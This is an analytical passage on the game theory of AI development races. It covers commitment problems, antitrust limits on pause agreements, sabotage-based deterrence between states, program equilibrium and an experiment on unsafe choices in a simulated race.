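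AI could shift the balance of power this quickly. In Gan's scenario, the response window more than halves during the first two years of a pause. An uncertain shift can also be enough to make A race. If A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its prospects will fall to 40% next year, and that they will otherwise stay at 70%, its prospects next year average 62.5%, and A races when B makes the offers.

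Sudden shifts in power are especially dangerous when the agreement itself causes them. Powell discusses bargaining over territory that also gives its holder a military advantage. Concessions that shift power only a little do not lead to war. But if the next strip of land includes a mountain pass, giving it up may shift power so much that the declining state fights first. If war destroys 20% of the value at stake, war is guaranteed only if the concession raises the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Automating AI research could cause a similarly large shift. A would have less to lose by breaking an agreement that let B advance right up to that point than by breaking one that stopped B well short of it.

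The model also fits AI poorly because it assumes that whoever wins a race wins for good, and no AI company has yet kept a lead for long. If victory instead gave the winner everything for a fixed number of years, after which the two went back to bargaining with A's chance of winning at 50%, A would race only if the lead lasted more than about eight years. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. There is good reason to share that worry if one expects superintelligence to settle matters permanently, but much less if one expects leads to erode.

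The problem also eases if B can hand over more at the start. When q is 50%, A is short by 1, the value of one year's benefits. B could make up the difference by transferring chips or company shares worth that much, and would still keep 4.4, compared with the 2.4 it gets from a race. Powell mentions borrowing and help from third parties as ways to make such a transfer. The countries could also slow the shift in power. If a limit on B's chips kept A's chance above 64%, A would be willing to wait without any promise about how B will behave later.

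### What an enforcer changes

An authority above both parties could hold B to the 60–40 split. B gains 0.2 a year by cutting A's share to 40%, so an annual fine of more than 0.2 would deter it. A then accepts the split, and both are better off than in a race. The authority does not have to make either side stronger or weaker, and it may never have to collect the fine.

A government can enforce restraint among the companies within its borders by licensing large training runs, fining companies that exceed a limit, or holding executives liable. No such authority exists above states, a condition international relations theorists call "anarchy". In Fearon's account, this absence can lead to war when power is shifting, because the declining state expects the terms of a future peace to be worse for it than a war fought now.

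Domestic enforcement also has limits. One Congress cannot bind the next, and Powell lists this alongside anarchy as a reason parties cannot commit. A company that expects lawmakers to repeal a limit has some reason to prepare for a race. A law that solves the commitment problem between firms can also create one between states, because a government that restrains its own companies may lose ground to a foreign rival.

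### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

Companies could try to enforce a pause themselves by signing a contract with penalties, but in the United States that contract might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts assess most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification. A standard example of the second group is an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is the form a coordinated pause takes.

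Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers stop work whenever tests find a dangerous capability in a model. They describe four versions, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the legal risk of each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Little, since there is no agreement |
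| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to test, notify one another and pause | Considerable, since courts may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Intermediate, since one company's failed test still stops the others |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None from complying |

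The legally safest pause that companies can adopt on their own is a voluntary one, which does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. Felstead observes that a pause would need commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating to work, and that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove an illegal agreement.

Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to an argument about catastrophic risks to outsiders, and notes that courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement outright when they have little experience of its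 kind. But a company that tested this could face years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, which a lenient federal government could not stop.

Even an existing promise could create legal problems. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to agree to accept its help. Felstead suggests that a court might treat this arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

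Legal risk can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the first stag hunt, mutual restraint was worth 3, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. If an agreement to restrain carries an expected legal cost between 1 and 2, mutual restraint is worth less than racing alone but still more than mutual racing. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance that the other will restrain itself is no longer enough and the agreement needs an enforcer.

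The government could remove this obstacle. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect joint safety work by AI companies. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. He opposes a general exemption because AI companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

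### Threats of sabotage

No higher authority can make states keep an agreement, but states could threaten each other directly. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expect a state that bids for AI dominance to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, at first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

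In the model's terms, sabotage could solve the commitment problem. If A can disable B's project next year as easily as today, A's bargaining position does not decline and it can wait. But this works only if A expects the option to last. If B is dispersing its data centres or moving them underground, A's power to stop the project is shrinking, which gives A a reason to strike now.

Sabotage is also tempting because it can destroy less value than a race. When a race destroyed 20% of the value, no way of negotiating could prevent a breakdown if A's later chance fell below 39%. If A could secure the same 70% by an attack that destroyed only 5%, that threshold would rise to 61%.

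Powell shows that no division is stable if a surprise attack gives too large an advantage. If war destroys 20% of what is being divided, no division is stable once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. If war destroys 5%, a difference of just over 5 points is enough. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot help them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later.

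He doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks these advantages mainly leave less room for agreement, which makes other problems harder to solve. Offensive cyber capabilities are changing much faster than artillery did before 1914, which makes that long peace a less reassuring precedent.

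Critics of the proposal have focused on what states can observe about each other. Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states cannot reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. David Abecassis, who worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, argued that the line that triggers sabotage has to be clearer and come earlier, while there is still time to act. These objections suggest that sabotage needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty. A state must also be willing to carry out the threat. If attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war worse than losing the race, the threat to do so is no more credible than a threat to restart a race that nobody would survive.

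### The voluntary steps of 2026

A company's own rules are the weakest form of commitment, because the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The theory predicts this for an unenforced pledge, since pausing hurts a company most when its rivals are close. By June, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

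A company that broke the voluntary White House accord would lose only its reputation. Auditors who report publicly could increase that loss, but a company that expects to win outright has little reason to value a reputation for keeping promises.

In September, the United States and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

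Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this is unconfirmed and the term is vague. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

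None of the reported terms limits how fast either country develops AI. A warning channel could still prevent a disaster in which a state mistakes a rival's accident for an attack. Shared testing methods might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer, which would help if they are in a stag hunt. Neither measure stops a country that grows stronger from demanding better terms later.

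Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In the model, controls like these can make the leader more willing to wait, because they slow the decline it fears. But the United States imposed them without offering China anything in return. A rising power that expects further controls while it restrains itself has less reason to do so, and more reason to build a chip supply that nobody else can cut off.

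## Agents who can bind themselves, and how people play

The commitment problem exists because a developer can promise one thing and later do another. If each developer could instead fix its decision rule in advance and let its rivals read it, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Most of the results so far also assume that every player works out its own best reply, which people often don't do.

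### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf. Each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by submitting a different program.

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each developer, racing alone 4, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. Suppose both developers submit a program with two instructions:

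- if the other program is identical to this one, restrain;
- otherwise, race.

The texts match, so both restrain and each gets 3. A developer that submits anything else will face a racing rival and can get at most 1. Racing would still be the better action if the rival's action were fixed, but here a developer that changes its program also changes what its rival does. An ordinary promise doesn't have this effect, because a developer can make one and race anyway. A program's text determines the action, so a rival that reads it knows what the developer will do.

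Tennenholtz also proves a general version for any game. The players can all submit the same program, which specifies how the others will punish any player who submits a different one. Any outcome they could reach by choosing independently is then an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to, which is 1 in the example. The folk theorem covers similar outcomes but, unlike program equilibrium, requires patient players and an open-ended future.

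Readable programs make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. If one developer submits a program that always races, the other can do no better than race.

### From matching texts to proofs

The matching program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs race, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two developers who both wanted restraint could fail to achieve it because they had worded the same rule differently.

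Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for programs that respond to what a rival program does instead of how it is written. A program can't simply run its rival to find out, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Their solution, FairBot, restrains if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its rival will restrain against it, and races otherwise. No rival can exploit FairBot unless those axioms prove something false.

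When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so mutual racing looks as plausible as mutual restraint. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the matter. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

- Let J be the statement that both programs restrain.
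- If J were provable, each program could find a proof that the other restrains.
- Each would then restrain, so J would be true.
- The axioms are strong enough to prove this whole chain of reasoning, so they prove that J is true if it is provable.
- By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove J. Both programs find the proof and restrain.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. A real program has to stop searching at some point, but the result still holds if the limit on the length of proofs is high enough.

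FairBot also restrains against a program that always restrains, although racing would earn it more. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their PrudentBot restrains only if it can also prove that its rival would race against a program that always races. It restrains against itself and against FairBot, but races against a program that always restrains. A developer with a rival like PrudentBot would therefore get 0 by promising to restrain whatever happens, and 3 by promising to restrain only if its rival does.

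*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simpler repair that needs no proofs. Its program restrains with a small probability and otherwise simulates its rival and does whatever the rival would do against it. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and two copies always restrain. A program that always races against it gets 4 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.15, which is less than it would get by restraining. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider programs of this type relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two rivals that act alike.

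### Conditional promises without computers

Companies and governments hire agents, publish terms and sign contracts instead of submitting code. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) treats all of these as commitment devices, which make one party's action depend on the device the other has chosen.

In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one or none at all, and it is better if the other spouse has also hired a flexible one. So each spouse should hire a flexible lawyer if there is any chance that the other will.

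Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a set of commitment devices that can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Nobody has to commit, since each player can still choose to play the original game. The result extends to larger groups if the players punishing a deviator can coordinate.

It also covers lotteries that neither side can rig. Suppose two developers, A and B, agree that only one of them should run a dangerous project. The project is worth 3 to the developer that runs it and 2 to the other, and both get nothing if they cannot settle who runs it. Each writes 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope. Under their contract, A runs the project if the numbers match and B runs it if they differ. A developer that picks its number at random expects 2.5 whatever its rival writes, so they don't need a referee to toss a coin.

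Conditional promises can also contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match what the other does, they keep their promises whether both restrain or both race. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by having each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action that results.

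### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In a 2026 passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily halt its work if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. If every leading developer made this promise to match, they could all keep racing without breaking it, because each would still be waiting for the others to slow down.

The statement is also a prediction about Anthropic's own conduct, with no penalty if it is wrong. According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The statement specifies none of these, nor does it specify which developers must take part or how much they must slow down. Anthropic does say that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions.

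Companies could improve the pledge by borrowing from the matching program. Each could promise to pause from a fixed date if every company on a list had signed the same text by then, with a named auditor to judge compliance. The condition would depend on signatures, which anyone can check, so no company would be waiting for another to pause first. Contracts work the same way, since they bind nobody until everyone has signed. Kalai and colleagues note that very many contracts may benefit both sides, so the parties usually have to talk to settle on one. Signing would still achieve little unless something made the companies comply, and Felstead's work shows that a contract that did so might be illegal.

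### What rivals can read of a company or a state

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, suggest that company bylaws, national constitutions and the weights of AI models could serve as programs. Bylaws and constitutions are public, but people interpret and can amend them, so a rival can read the rules without knowing how a board or cabinet will apply them.

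One of their theorems concerns undetectable deviations, which a player has if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its rival. If both players have them, and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means both players race. Partial transparency is therefore useless if what a rival sees reveals nothing about what the developer will actually do. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, where a rival sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs and the program can do anything on the rest. Similarly, a company inspected only during scheduled visits could do anything between them.

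They also compute the equilibria for a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual restraint, 0 for mutual racing and −1 for restraining alone. The equilibria fall into three groups: those where both players always restrain, those where both always race, and those where they choose among programs at random, restrain together 61% of the time and receive an average payoff of 1.5 each. In every equilibrium where both always restrain, each player uses a version of FairBot at least one-ninth of the time. When Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about its rival, more transparency generally raised the highest level of cooperation that an equilibrium could support. However, every equilibrium of the original game that involves no randomising remains an equilibrium at any level of transparency, so even full transparency would not rule out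 a race.

Chips that automatically blocked forbidden training runs would be the closest thing to a submitted program, because nobody would have to decide again whether to comply. But Ansari rated hardware that enforces limits among the least developed mechanisms.

Binding commitments also don't solve the problem that only the developer knows how much it would lose by pausing. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who make conditional commitments after learning something that others don't know. They can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know, so the inefficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem remains. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose a player's private information only if the other player's device meets some condition. This makes more outcomes possible, including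 fully efficient ones in some games where unconditional disclosure would not achieve them. A developer would need some way to prove how much it would lose by pausing, which is hard when most of the loss is a missed chance of winning.

### An AI race with real players

The theory so far describes what calculating players would do, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people played. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race, and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

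In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. The rules were these:

- a safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe one 1.5 steps;
- in each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe one, who got 0.6;
- the race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the expected length was nine rounds;
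- the company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 each in a tie;
- a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's choices that were unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, both players saw what the other had chosen.

One benchmark is the case where players choose the same action in every round. If the maximum risk is r, a player who is always unsafe against an always-safe rival gets 121.6(1 − r) on average, and the rival gets 5.4. Two players who are always safe get 59 each, and two who are always unsafe get 68(1 − r) each. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when r is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual safe play is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1% it is the only one.

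| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe alone | Game | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | stag hunt | 56% |

None of the groups was in a prisoner's dilemma, which would have required a maximum risk between about 13% and 51.5%. Two were in stag hunts, with maximum risks of 60% and 90%. By the formula for required confidence, a player in the 60% group should play safe only if at least 68% confident that the other player will, while a player in the 90% group needs only 3% confidence. But participants made unsafe choices equally often in both groups.

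The benchmark leaves out strategies that change during the race, so this doesn't mean that the players were careless. A player who is unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race at the 90% risk level, being unsafe once carries only a 10% risk of a setback and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Once players can respond to each other, playing safe in every round regardless of the rival's moves is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

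Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected participants to play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and expected each participant's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They later added a group with a 10% risk, which played significantly less safely than the other two.

Their main findings come from exploratory analysis after these predictions failed. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high, controlling for the player's own last choice and position in the race. There is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly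 more likely to be unsafe. In a more complex analysis, being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely after both players had been safe, but the result was barely significant. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead was the opposite.

The experiment also differs from an AI race in ways that matter for restraint. Players could not talk or make agreements. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race faced no danger, whereas in most of the models discussed so far a catastrophe would hit everyone. Online participants playing for a few pounds may also behave differently from boards and governments. But if leaders tend to copy what their rivals have just done, visible restraint could spread as racing does.

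### Evolutionary models of the race

Since 2020, Han and various co-authors have used evolutionary game theory to study how rewards, penalties, regulation and differences between developers change the amount of unsafe development in idealised AI races. Players in these models copy strategies that have earned more, and occasionally try another at random, rather than calculating a best reply. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, the earlier models often left out the strategy of starting unsafe and then copying the opponent's last move, which resembles what many participants did.

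They therefore built a new model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent, one after a safe start and one after an unsafe start. If players reliably adopt whichever strategy earns more, always unsafe prevails when the maximum risk is below about 20%, and copying after an unsafe start prevails between about 20% and 60%. Nearly all choices are unsafe in both ranges. Above 60%, copying after a safe start prevails and almost no choices are unsafe.

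These thresholds differ from the benchmark's 51.5% and 92.1% because players can now retaliate. The model supports restraint for the same reason a repeated game does, but the restraint that spreads is conditional, and players who are always safe die out.

The participants showed no such sudden change. To fit this behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make copying in their model much less reliable. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone who earned 50 points more copies that person's strategy only 62% of the time. The model then matches the broad pattern, but this is weak confirmation because they designed the model after seeing the data and chose the setting to fit. Still, the result shows that raising the danger past a theoretical threshold may change behaviour much less than an equilibrium analysis suggests.

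### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

Katja Grace has asked what makes it so hard for AI companies to coordinate. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and they are rich, capable and well connected. If they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, she thinks they could probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to verify it. China's leader would have to agree too, but she sees no obvious reason why he wouldn't respond to argument or incentives.

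Much of the theory supports her. Leaders who would rather stop together than win a dangerous race are in a stag hunt, and a few people who can meet in one room have a good chance of coordinating to stop. They can create common knowledge by talking, and in such a small group the others would notice free riding.

However, people who fear AI do not necessarily want to pause. Hassabis has said he thinks he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei called pausing undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A leader may also believe that their own company can build AI safely. Two such leaders might each prefer a 49% chance of controlling everything, with a 2% chance of disaster, to a guaranteed half share. They would be in a deadlock, and would keep racing even if they trusted each other to pause.

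Even leaders who wanted to pause might not be able to. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on others for their power, and may keep it only while their companies make progress. Musk owns more of his company but still needs capital from investors who expect growth. If a chief executive paused development, the board could appoint someone who would resume it, and a government could intervene if it thought the pause would let a rival state take the lead.

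These constraints weaken each leader's confidence in the others. Suppose four companies agree to pause, any one of them could spoil the pause by racing, and each leader has a 90% chance of keeping their company to the agreement. If those chances are independent, each leader can be only 73% confident that the other three will comply. That is too low for the earlier stag hunt, in which a developer needed to be 80% confident. If each leader's chance were 95%, each could be 86% confident in the other three, and the pause could go ahead.

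Grace's objection is therefore a good answer to the claim that coordination is impossible, but whether these leaders could succeed depends partly on how secure they are in their jobs. The companies could make the agreement less dependent on individuals by writing conditional pledges into charters that only their shareholders could amend. A new chief executive could not then simply drop the pledge, and rivals could read its exact terms.
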